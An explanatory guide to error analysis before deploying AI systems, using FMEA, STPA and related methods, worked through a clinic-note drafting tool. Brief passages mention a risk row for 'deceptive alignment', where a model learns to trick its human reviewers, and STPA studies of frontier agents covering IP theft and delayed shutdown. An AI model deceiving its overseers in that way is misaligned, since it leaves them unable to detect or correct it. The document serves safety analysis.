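# Error analysis before an AI system is deployed: what can go wrong, what harm it does, and who would notice

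## What an error analysis is and where the method comes from

An error analysis of an AI system examines how the system can go wrong in a particular use, what harm each kind of mistake could do, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. The developer usually carries it out before release, and a hospital or public body may do the same before buying a system. The result is a table with one row for each kind of mistake, which the people responsible use to decide whether to deploy the system, change it first or drop it. Most of the method comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US armed forces introduced for their equipment in 1949. Some AI companies now ask for parts of the method in their internal rules, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

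A tool that writes clinic notes is a convenient example. It records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it, and has a language model draft the note. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft. The note then enters the patient's record, where other doctors rely on it.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two such tools each produce 1,000 notes (the numbers are invented), and 50 of each tool's notes contain one error, so both score 95%. The first tool garbles 45 words and misses 5 allergies, while the second garbles 5 words and misses 45 allergies. Doctors correct almost every garbled word, because it looks wrong, but they restore only one missing allergy in five. The records then lack 4 allergies with the first tool and 36 with the second.

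Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random, or whether a failure was a formatting slip or a deleted file. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

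*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on cases modelled on real requests from physicians to specialists. Physicians rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. The automatic grader often counted implied advice as missing, so the real share may be lower. Omissions still deserve attention, because an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

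Two equally accurate AI systems can also differ in who notices their errors. In the experiment behind *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an AI assistant that was right 75% of the time. They rejected its wrong advice more often when the experimenters had tuned it to miss few positive cases than when they had tuned it to raise few false alarms. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) suggests that people have more chances to correct an AI whose mistakes differ from their own. AI assistance brought smaller gains in the task where their mistakes and the AI's overlapped most. Both experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the percentages are dated, but I expect the kind of mistake still affects whether people notice it.

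### From error to harm

If a patient mentions, while talking about something else, that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the draft note leaves this out, the note has an *error* because it lacks something it should have contained. An analyst needs both an intended use and a reference standard to tell such an error from good editing. The *intended use* is the task, users, inputs and setting for which the developer offers the tool. The *reference standard* is whatever the analyst compares the output with, in this case the recording.

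An *error type*, which engineers call a failure mode, is a recognisable way of being wrong, such as "omitted allergy". *Beyond human ears*, an article on AI tools that write clinical notes, describes others, including recording examinations that never took place and misreading remarks and turning them into a wrong treatment plan.

A *hazard* is an unsafe state of the system as a whole. For example, once the doctor has signed the note, the patient's record shows no allergy, although she is still well. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) tries two engineering methods on machine learning: FMEA, which starts from failures, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which identifies unsafe system states. The distinction is useful because a hazard can arise even when the output has no error, for instance when a correct note reaches the record after the next doctor has written a prescription.

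The *harm pathway* is the chain of events that leads from the error to an injury or loss. Here a second doctor reads the record and prescribes penicillin, which the patient takes. The *harm* is her allergic reaction. Pathways can be longer. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that invented or missing details may carry over from notes into the risk scores and quality dashboards that hospitals compute from them. Pathways also differ between clinics that use the same tool. According to *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, how clinicians configure the tool and how much time they have for review help determine when a faulty note has consequences.

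Three quantities describe each error type. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if nobody corrects the error. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines it as the worst potential consequence of a failure and divides it into four categories, from catastrophic (a failure that may cause death or the loss of a weapon system) to minor (one that only requires unscheduled repair). The missing penicillin allergy is catastrophic on that scale, and a misspelt street name is minor.

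*Occurrence* is how often the error type appears, and it means little without a denominator. Two omitted allergies per 1,000 notes is a rate of 0.2%, but if patients mention an allergy in only 50 of those consultations, the error rate among those 50 is 4%.

*Detectability* is the chance that, once an error has occurred, someone or something notices and corrects it before it does harm. A doctor will probably notice a draft that gives the patient the wrong sex, but a missing allergy is harder to notice because nothing in the draft points to it. FMEA forms usually give higher scores to errors that are harder to detect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates "lack of detectability" on a scale that runs from a chance below 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 20%. The top of that scale is too coarse for drafts that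 a busy person has to read, because a doctor who overlooks a third of the omissions would get the same rating as one who overlooks nearly all of them. The measured share of errors overlooked is therefore more useful to a team.

### From military equipment to AI

FMEA grew out of US military reliability engineering. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces it to a 1949 armed forces procedure, MIL-P-1629, and dates its use in the car industry to the mid-1970s, when Ford adopted it. NASA's contractors had used versions of it in the 1960s.

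The Department of Defense's 1980 standard sets out the full procedure. Analysts define the system, draw its functions as blocks, and list every way in which each part or function can fail. They trace the effects of each failure on the part itself, the next level, and the whole system. They assign a severity, write down how an operator would learn of the failure, and propose a correction. According to the foreword, the most common criticism of the method was that it did little to improve designs, mainly because teams carried it out too late or without enough contact with the designers. That is still a good reason to begin an error analysis well before release.

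The 1980 standard did not apply to software, and adapting its method from hardware to AI is a large step. A hardware analyst can use drawings to see where to look for failures, and the standard refers to a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. Language models have no equivalent of either. A model can leave an allergy out of its output while every component runs as designed, and no handbook lists how often this happens. Developers have to find many of the error types by reading outputs and measure the rates themselves. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that such measurements hold for the exact configuration tested, so a team that changes a prompt, model or tool must retest whatever the change affects.

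*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) brought FMEA into a framework for internal AI audits, and its team knew of no earlier use of the method for ethical risks in production-scale AI. Others have since applied it to narrow clinical tools and to speculative risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through a row for "deceptive alignment", in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick its human reviewers. The row lists catastrophic severity, low but non-zero occurrence and extremely low detection. No one can yet check these judgements against a count, as a clinic can with omitted allergies. Pan and colleagues give a general table of AI failure modes with their causes, warning signals and controls. It works well as a list of prompts, but it has no columns for severity or occurrence, so a developer must work those out for the particular use.

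The method builds up from single failures. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* notes that it depends on the knowledge of the experts taking part and cannot find complex system-level failures.

### Two meanings of detection

"Detection" in an FMEA can mean finding a fault in testing before release, or noticing an error during use before it does harm. An analyst who confuses the two may think a tool has a safeguard that it lacks.

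In the US Department of Defense standard, detection means noticing a failure during operation. The analyst records what would alert the operator, such as a warning light, and classes a failure as undetectable if nothing would. For an undetectable failure, the analyst must also consider what would happen if a second failure followed.

Car makers use the same word, "detection", for tests before production. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment AIAG and VDA* (2018) presents the draft of a handbook that the US and German car industries wrote together. On its Detection scale for designs, the worst rating, 10, applies when no test can find the failure before the design goes to production. A separate scale, called Monitoring, covers the car on the road. On that scale, 10 means that nothing detects the fault in the time the system can tolerate it, or at all, and 1 means that the system always detects the fault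 itself and responds in time. The published handbook kept this division and added a chapter on monitoring, which AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page lists among the major changes. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) also has separate rating criteria for monitoring.

A developer runs 500 recorded consultations through the clinic-note tool and finds ten omitted allergies. This is detection in the first sense. It helps to estimate occurrence and may lead to a repair, but it doesn't show whether a tired doctor at the end of the afternoon will notice the next missing allergy. Detectability concerns whether the doctor notices, which only a test with doctors can measure.

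### Errors that nobody registers

*Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter in Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* for designers of AI products, sorts errors partly by whether the user perceives them. A user may see an error where the system works as intended, for example when a friend's flight confirmation creates an unwanted calendar entry. In a *background error*, the system is wrong, but neither the user nor the system detects it. The Guidebook's example is a search engine that returns a false result to someone who cannot recognise it as false.

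The same problem could arise in an eye clinic. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* describes a draft that proposes a check-up in six months for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and needs to be seen in three months. Six months is an ordinary interval, so the error doesn't look odd. Similarly, in computer infrastructure, *FailureAtlas* (2026) separates "loud" failures of language-model services, such as crashes, from "silent" ones, such as lost turns of a conversation or the substitution of a cheaper model. Monitoring only status codes, response times and error rates will miss the silent failures.

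Google PAIR concludes that user feedback is unlikely to reveal background errors and that a team needs a dedicated quality process to look for them. The number of reports depends on how often an error occurs, how often users notice it, and how often they report what they notice. Suppose a tool omits 20 allergies per 1,000 notes, and doctors notice one in five and report half of those. The developer receives 2 reports. If the tool also garbles 6 words in the same notes, and doctors notice all of them and report half, the developer receives 3 reports about garbled words. A developer who ranked errors by number of reports would therefore put the garbled words above the missing allergies.

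### What a filled row looks like

The analysis produces an *error register*, which is derived from the military worksheet and has one row for each error type. The row below is laid out vertically to make it easier to read, and its figures are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error type | The draft omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Cause | The patient mentions it in passing, and the model drops it when it condenses the conversation |
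| Harm pathway | Doctor signs the note; record shows no allergy; another doctor prescribes the drug; patient takes it and has a reaction |
| Severity | Catastrophic: the reaction can kill |
| Occurrence | 6 omissions in 300 test consultations in which a patient mentioned an allergy (2%) |
| Detectability | Doctors restored 12 of 40 allergies that testers had deliberately removed from drafts (30%) |
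| Response | Show every allergy mentioned in the recording beside the draft, and require the doctor to confirm the list before signing; then repeat both tests |

Many FMEA teams convert such entries into points and multiply them, but calculating in the original units is more direct. In 10,000 consultations in which a patient mentions an allergy, the tool would omit the allergy about 200 times. Doctors would correct about 60 of these omissions, and about 140 would remain in signed notes. Engineers would call these *residual errors*, since they have passed every check. Few will injure anyone, because a later doctor must first prescribe the drug the patient is allergic to and the pharmacist must miss the problem too. The number of injuries needs a separate estimate, which depends on the clinic as much as on the tool.

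## Describing the intended use and working out possible errors from the design

A team can predict many of a tool's errors from its purpose and design, before reading any of its output. The team starts by writing down how the tool will be used, because the same draft can be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another. A doctor who reads the draft two minutes after the consultation still remembers the remark about penicillin, but if a colleague signs it three days later, nobody who was in the room has checked it.

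### Describing the use

The entries below describe an invented deployment of the clinic-note tool.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the task? | Draft a note from the recording of one consultation, without suggesting diagnoses or treatment |
| Who uses it, and with what expertise? | Family doctors who have had an hour's training with the tool |
| What are the input conditions? | Adults, seen in person, speaking English without an interpreter; one microphone on the desk |
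| Who sees the output, and when? | The doctor, before the next patient comes in; after signing, other clinicians, the pharmacist and the patient |
| What decision follows? | Prescriptions, referrals and the date of the next visit |
| Can anyone undo it? | The doctor can amend a signed note, but nobody can undo a dose that the patient has taken |
| What does the tool replace? | Notes that the doctor typed herself, often in the evening |

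The input conditions determine which recordings the team needs for its tests. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, cites a study of home-health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients. Kuhn suspects similar problems with interpreters, impaired speech and unfamiliar accents, though researchers have not measured all of these in note-writing tools. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison in which AI-assisted notes were as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. A developer who has tested the tool only with adults should say so in the description, and the clinic needs a way to keep it off during children's appointments.

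Teams easily forget some of the people who will read an AI system's output. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, points out that ambient scribes can also write patient letters, referrals and discharge letters. If the description of intended use mentions only the doctor, the analysis will miss the letter that a patient reads at home with nobody to ask.

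The last row of the table gives the baseline. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, and often work on them into the evening. Tired doctors also forget to record allergies, so the team should check a sample of the old notes in the same way as the new drafts. Typing the note may also have had a hidden benefit, because it made the doctor go back over the consultation in her mind, and reading a finished draft may not.

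MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) recommends that developers also record unintended uses and involve future users. For this tool, a doctor might say that relatives often describe their own symptoms during a visit, or that she would like to use the tool for telephone calls. The team can then test those situations or rule them out.

### Choosing the reference standard

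The recording is an obvious standard for a tool that works from recordings, but Kuhn notes that it omits findings the doctor saw and did not mention, gestures, and reasoning she kept to herself. If a patient points to her left knee and says "this one", but the draft records "right knee", no listener can tell from the audio that the draft is wrong.

The doctor's own note fills some of those gaps, but it can have omissions of its own. If the doctor forgot an allergy and the tool caught it, a comparison with her note would wrongly count the allergy as invented. Scripted consultations with actors avoid both problems, because the team knows in advance what a correct note must contain, but actors tend to speak more clearly than sick people do. For real consultations, a reasonable compromise is to check what people said against the recording, and what the doctor saw against a short list she writes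 straight afterwards.

The team also needs a rule for what belongs in a note. The recording shows whether the patient mentioned her father's heart attack, but not whether a note about a sprained ankle should include it. Clinicians will disagree about such cases, so two of them should judge the same notes separately and then compare answers. Some disagreements arise because one of them missed a sentence, and these are resolved when both listen to the recording again. Others come from a vague rule, which the team should rewrite and reapply to the notes already judged.

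The remaining disagreements are real differences about good practice, and the team can carry them through the calculation instead of forcing a consensus. Suppose that, of 200 notes, one clinician finds an important omission in 30, the other in 24, and both in 18. At least one of them objects to 36 notes (30 + 24 − 18). The omission rate is then 9% if both must agree and 18% if one objection is enough. If the team would make the same decision at either rate, it can leave the dispute open. Otherwise, a third clinician can decide the contested cases, or the team can count every objection for errors that could kill and require agreement for the rest. The team should choose between these methods before it sees which one favours the tool.

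### Screening an idea before building it

A team can sometimes use the description to reject an idea before anyone writes code. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for what harmful ideas have in common. They gathered 478 cases of harm from two public incident databases and the research literature, excluding deliberate misuse such as deepfake pornography, and merged similar cases to get 261. They then added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774. Five researchers labelled the likely causes and sorted the labels in weekly meetings over a year.

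The result is seven grids, or matrices, of three rows and three columns. In each, a team places its idea on two scales and sees whether it lands in a high-risk cell. Three of them carry most of the decision:

- the performance the team can expect, against the performance the task needs
- the expected gap in performance between groups of people, against how much such a gap matters
- the expected performance, against the severity of the errors

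The other four help with those judgements. They cover the quality of the data, important facts that the model cannot observe, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how hard errors are to detect and correct.

Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show how the screen works. Both use public administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. Staff on the child-welfare hotline use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a family, and a score above a threshold requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. A false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a miss can leave a child in danger. Hello Baby uses its prediction to offer parents of newborns support, which they may decline. A false alarm in this system leads to an unnecessary offer, and families it misses can still use the services open to everyone.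 Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate accuracy is enough for Hello Baby, but that the screening tool needs more accuracy than the records are likely to support.

In the grid on detection, Saxena and colleagues put the drafting of legal motions with ChatGPT in a high-risk cell, because a lawyer must check every citation and argument, which uses up the time saved. The clinic-note tool would have the same problem if a doctor could find missing allergies only by replaying the whole recording. The developer should therefore ask at this stage whether there is a quicker way to check, such as showing the relevant sentences from the transcript beside the draft.

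The study supports the questions better than it supports using the grids as a test. About 28 outside researchers and practitioners commented on them, but the published comparisons concern systems whose results were already known. No team tested whether using the grids on new ideas would lead it to drop the bad ones and keep the good ones. The scale for expected performance also dates quickly. In 2025 Saxena and colleagues wrote that language models could not understand time well enough to sort the Star Wars films correctly, but current models do this easily.

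### Working upwards from each step with FMEA

Once an idea has passed the screen, a team can use FMEA to list its possible errors by following the work step by step. In radiotherapy, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, people from several professions map the process and try to predict every failure that could occur at each step. The map should include what people do as well as what the software does. A task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine found that errors in radiotherapy came more often from workflow than from equipment and software.

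The map for the clinic-note tool might have six steps. The first four follow Kuhn's account of how such tools work. Each row gives one of several possible failures.

| Step | What should happen | A possible failure | Result in the draft or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The microphone picks up everything said | The patient mentions her allergy while facing the wall | No trace of the allergy |
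| Transcription | Software turns speech into text | "Fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty" | More than three times the real dose |
| Speaker labelling | Software records who said what | The doctor's question about chest pain becomes the patient's statement | A symptom that the patient does not have |
| Drafting | A language model condenses the transcript | The model loses the "no" in "no fever" | A reversed finding |
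| Transfer | The draft goes into the patient's record | The previous patient's record is still open | A note about somebody else |
| Review | The doctor corrects and signs the draft | She skims a long draft between patients | Any of the errors above, now signed |

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rows connect because the effect of a failure at one level becomes the failure at the next level up. "Fifty" is the effect of a mishearing in the transcription step and a faulty input to the drafting step, where a language model will usually copy it into a fluent sentence. Following an error through the steps shows where a check would still help. Comparing the draft with the transcript can't catch "fifty", because both contain it, but comparing the draft with the audio or the patient's last prescription could.

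Besides depending on the experts in the room, FMEA has other weaknesses at this stage. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, report that it tends to overlook problems where one subsystem meets another. Sulaman and colleagues note that it considers one cause at a time. Suppose the microphone misses a patient saying that her dose has changed, and the tool fills gaps in the draft from last year's note. The first fault alone would leave the dose blank, which the doctor would see, and filling gaps from the old note does no harm while doses stay the same. Together they produce a plausible but outdated dose, and a team going through the table row by row could easily miss that combination.

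### Working downwards from losses with STPA

Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

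System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such cases by starting from the outcomes that people want to avoid. It has four steps.

The team begins by naming the *losses*, outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the clinic-note tool, losses include injury to a patient and a breach of a patient's privacy. The matching hazards might be that clinicians rely on a record that is missing, wrong or out of date, and that the clinic holds a recording the patient did not agree to. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component at this point, because writing "the transcription fails" would lead the team to overlook other causes of a wrong record.

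The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the *control structure*. The doctor controls the patient's record by writing and signing notes, and the draft on her screen is part of her feedback. The clinic's manager controls the doctor's timetable, and the developer controls the tool through updates. An instruction or decision that passes down this structure is a *control action*.

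In the third step, the team asks how each control action could cause a hazard if it is not given, given wrongly, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. The table applies these questions to two of the doctor's actions.

| Control action | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the consultation | The doctor forgets to start the tool and later writes a thin note from memory | She records a patient who has refused | She starts after the patient has listed her medicines | She stops before the patient mentions an allergy at the door, or lets the recording run into the next visit |
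| Sign the draft | The note stays unsigned, and the next doctor cannot see it | She signs a draft that omits an allergy | She signs after another doctor has already prescribed | Does not apply, since signing is a single act |

Leveson and Thomas call each entry an *unsafe control action* and want it to include who acts, what goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows. Signing the draft is usually the right thing to do, so the error has to be written as "signs when the draft omits an allergy", not just "signs".

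The team keeps an entry even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. A pharmacist may catch the penicillin prescription, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which she doesn't. The physicists' task group similarly recommended that analysts using FMEA in radiotherapy disregard existing quality checks while they assess the risks. This is sensible when a team is making a list, because if it drops an error on the assumption that the pharmacist would notice, nobody will test whether she does.

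In the fourth step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. Leveson and Thomas call these explanations *loss scenarios*. The doctor may sign a bad draft because she believes the tool highlights anything doubtful, when it highlights only words it could not hear. She may also sign it because the manager has left only one minute between patients. The team also considers correct actions that have no effect. For example, the doctor might restore the allergy in the draft after the tool has sent a referral letter based on the old version.

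In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a far more capable system, an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. He looked for causes of one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property. Some were technical, such as an unnoticed failure of a command to clear the agent's memory. Others were organisational, such as staff who see a problem but delay a shutdown because a commercial deadline is close. A list of the model's wrong outputs would not include that delay. Mylius also observed that the frontier companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way to find hazards.

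His paper shows that the method can be applied to such a system, but not that it works better than the alternatives. He did not compare it with another technique, and he says that other systematic approaches might have found the same causes. To show how much effort the method takes, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about these sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although it depends on a judgement about what would have happened.

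Timing deserves more attention once an AI system can act without waiting for approval. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same four questions to engineers who supervise a frontier model. One of the unsafe actions it lists is a correct instruction from an engineer that arrives after the model has finished the task badly. A doctor has longer to react to a clinic note because the note waits for a signature.

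### What each method finds and misses

In the clinic-note example, FMEA identified the errors inside the draft, such as the swapped speaker, "fifty" for "fifteen" and the reversed finding. STPA grouped all of these under one entry, "signs a draft that is wrong", which is too coarse for an error register because a doctor may notice one kind of error and overlook another. But STPA also identified the allergy mentioned at the door, the note signed too late and the uncorrected referral letter. In each of those cases, the software may have worked exactly as its designers intended. A careful FMEA team could have found them too, especially if its map included the doctor's actions, but the method would not have prompted the team to look for them.

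Published comparisons disagree about how much better STPA is than older methods. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. They add that in some cases analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is the most useful kind of test, but they give no figures for it and refer readers to presentations at workshops on STPA, which Leveson herself developed. Teikari concluded more cautiously, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods ignored.

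Sulaman and colleagues found a smaller difference. They carried out an FMEA of a car system that warns of collisions and brakes if the driver doesn't react, and the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Sulaman was the lead author of both papers, so knowledge from the STPA may have helped the FMEA.

The number of entries on each list doesn't show whether FMEA or STPA is the better method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One study applied both to the same treatment. It listed 132 failure modes using FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios using STPA. Failure modes and causal scenarios are different units, so their counts can't be usefully compared. Even within FMEA, the counts depend on how finely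 a team divides the work. One study in the review covered three hospital sites offering the same kind of treatment, and their lists had 135, 104 and 146 entries.

For a tool like this one, it makes sense to use FMEA for the whole pipeline and STPA for the few points where a person or the software makes a decision that others rely on. Both sets of findings can go into the same register. Who does the analysis probably matters as much as the method. Physicists took part in 92% of the radiotherapy studies and physicians in 75%. An equivalent team for clinic notes would include a doctor who uses the tool and a pharmacist or nurse who has to act on other people's notes.

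### Guide words, incident records and the error audit

Safety engineers have long used *guide words* to help teams think of possible errors when they run out of ideas. The words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the process industries adopted in the 1970s. A team combines each part of a process with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the drafting step, "no" could mean that the note omits an allergy, and "more" that it records an examination that never took place. "Less" could mean that it says "chest pain" where the patient said "chest pain when climbing stairs", and "reverse" that it lists a denied symptom as a reported one. Adding "early" and "late" covers some of the timing problems found with STPA.

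*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) reports that too many guide words produce an unmanageable number of combinations, while too few leave gaps. It also reports that no systematic method exists for adapting the words to a new field. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) suggests that most of the familiar words should carry over to machine learning, but that some deviations probably need new ones. Two possible new guide words for the clinic-note tool are "wrong person", for family history recorded as the patient's own, and "too certain", for a suspected diagnosis presented as established. Kuhn describes both errors, and none of the usual words leads directly to them.

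Incident records show errors that have already happened. A team can search the two databases that Saxena and colleagues used, as well as complaints about similar products. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, for example, drew on what users of note-writing tools had posted online. A team can also borrow from a published analysis, such as the Geneva list of 14 failure modes in the worked examples. Incidents from other fields need to be adapted to the setting where the system will be used. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In the clinic, the equivalent might be a patient letter that promises a referral the doctor never made.

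These records can show that an error is possible, but not how common it is. Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates, because the reports rarely include how many times people used the system without trouble. Like user reports, the records also over-represent errors that somebody noticed.

For a team without a safety engineer, the error-audit worksheet in Google PAIR's Guidebook is an easier start. People from different parts of the product team spend about an hour collecting examples of errors, with screenshots or logs where a prototype exists. For each error, they record which users it affects, whether the stakes are high or low, and whether it is a system limitation, a context error or a background error. They then go through questions about its source. One question is whether users have connected the product to another system without knowing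 which of the two is in control. In the clinic, the team might find that the record software imports its own medication list and that doctors don't know which list overwrites the other.

An hour is enough to find the obvious problems. The form's weak point is its first box, where the team describes what the user sees when the error occurs. The user sees nothing unusual during a background error, so the team will have to fill in those rows from the FMEA and STPA tables.

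### Using a language model to draft the analysis

Much of this work involves asking the same question about each item in turn, which suits language models. In an early trial, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) used ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and concluded that such models might be useful to a human analyst. By 2025 researchers were giving models more structure. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios to speed up engineers' work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gave models a checklist of six ways a control action can go wrong and found them effective at working through it, with practitioners reviewing the results.

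Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) went further in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* and built the checklist into software. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With three controllers, three actions each and four types of unsafe action, that makes 36 slots. This guarantees coverage only of the actions in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the patient, who could correct the note when she reads it, there will be no slot for her failing to correct it.

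The choice of model makes a large difference. Tetteh and colleagues had pairs of models analyse the tool itself and counted how many of its 29 safety principles appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Newer models may well do better. But the researchers wrote the principles themselves and scored the results by matching text patterns, so the score measures agreement with their list. Nobody knows how many real hazards are missing from both that list and the models' results.

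The paper also reports that, without safeguards, such tools cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". In an earlier run, coverage seemed to jump to 100%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the run under fixed settings. Runs on different systems produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions each, and somebody has to read them all. A team that uses a model in this way should save the prompt and the model version. It should also write its own short list before looking at the model's, because otherwise people may just edit what the model produced and never think about what it left out.

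*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports that engineering documents written by language models closely resembled experts' documents on an automatic measure of similarity, but a close reading found requirements fixed too early, unnecessary detail and estimates without evidence. A model asked to complete the register for the clinic-note tool may well enter an occurrence of 1% for omitted allergies, and the figure will look as reliable as a measured one. The team should leave the occurrence and detectability columns empty until it has test results.

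## Finding error types by reading the system's outputs

A team builds its tables of possible errors from the system's design. When the team reads outputs, it learns which of those errors do happen and usually finds others that nobody predicted. An expert reads a sample of outputs, describes each fault in plain words, and sorts the descriptions into types. This procedure comes from qualitative social research.

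### Drawing the sample and describing the faults

The sample should resemble real use. For the clinic-note tool, recordings from a small pilot are the best source. A simulated deployment can substitute for a pilot, and it also helps with estimating rates. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, advise developers to start with about 100 varied outputs and to read at least the first 30 before looking at any suggestions from an AI model.

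A random sample keeps errors in their true proportions but can miss rare types. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of AI-written computer code, drew 300 examples at random from each of two families of errors and accepted that some types might not appear. A team can instead draw two samples: a random one for counting errors, and one of difficult cases, such as long visits or relatives who talk over the patient, used only to find new types. Mixing the two would make errors from difficult cases look more common than they are.

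Readers should start without a checklist, which would steer them towards errors the team already expects. Their descriptions of errors should be specific, such as "patient said ibuprofen upset her stomach, draft says she is allergic to it". Husain and Shankar suggest starting by recording only the first error in each output, because an early error often causes the later ones. That suits an agent that takes many steps in order, but most errors in a clinic note are independent, and a reader who stopped at the first would miss those in the treatment plan, which usually comes last.

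The people who read the system's outputs need to know the subject. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge a language model's answers about their own papers. One answer described how a set of microphones was tested. A developer noted that it lacked detail and left out crucial information, while the scientist also saw that it had the sequence of tests wrong. The team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers.

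### Turning the notes into types

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), Li, Bahsoon and Chen give explicit rules for grouping failures into types. They collected 397 failures of AI agents from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They merged two labels if both named the same mechanism, and split a label if it covered failures with different causes, warning signs or remedies. They kept a type only if it helped someone diagnose or repair a failure.

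Each type then needs a definition that settles the doubtful cases. For the clinic-note tool, one might look like this:

| Part of the definition | Omitted allergy |
|---|---|
| Counts | The patient or a relative reports an allergic reaction to a drug, and the draft does not mention it |
| Doesn't count | The patient says a drug made her sleepy, and the draft leaves this out (label as "omitted side effect") |
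| Boundary case | The draft says "allergies discussed" without naming the drug. This counts, because the next doctor cannot act on it |

When a new error type appears, the team has to recheck the outputs it has already read. Otherwise, a type first noticed in the eightieth note will look rarer than it is. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes software that does this rechecking as the reader works.

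### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two people now label the same outputs separately, using the written definitions. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs to which they give the same label, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians judge whether each of 100 faults is an omission. Both say yes to 40 and no to 40. The first alone says yes to 12, and the second alone to 8, so they agree on 80% of the faults. Overall, the first says yes to 52% and the second to 48%. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said yes 25% of the time (0.52 × 0.48) and no another 25% (0.48 × 0.52). Chance agreement is therefore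 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

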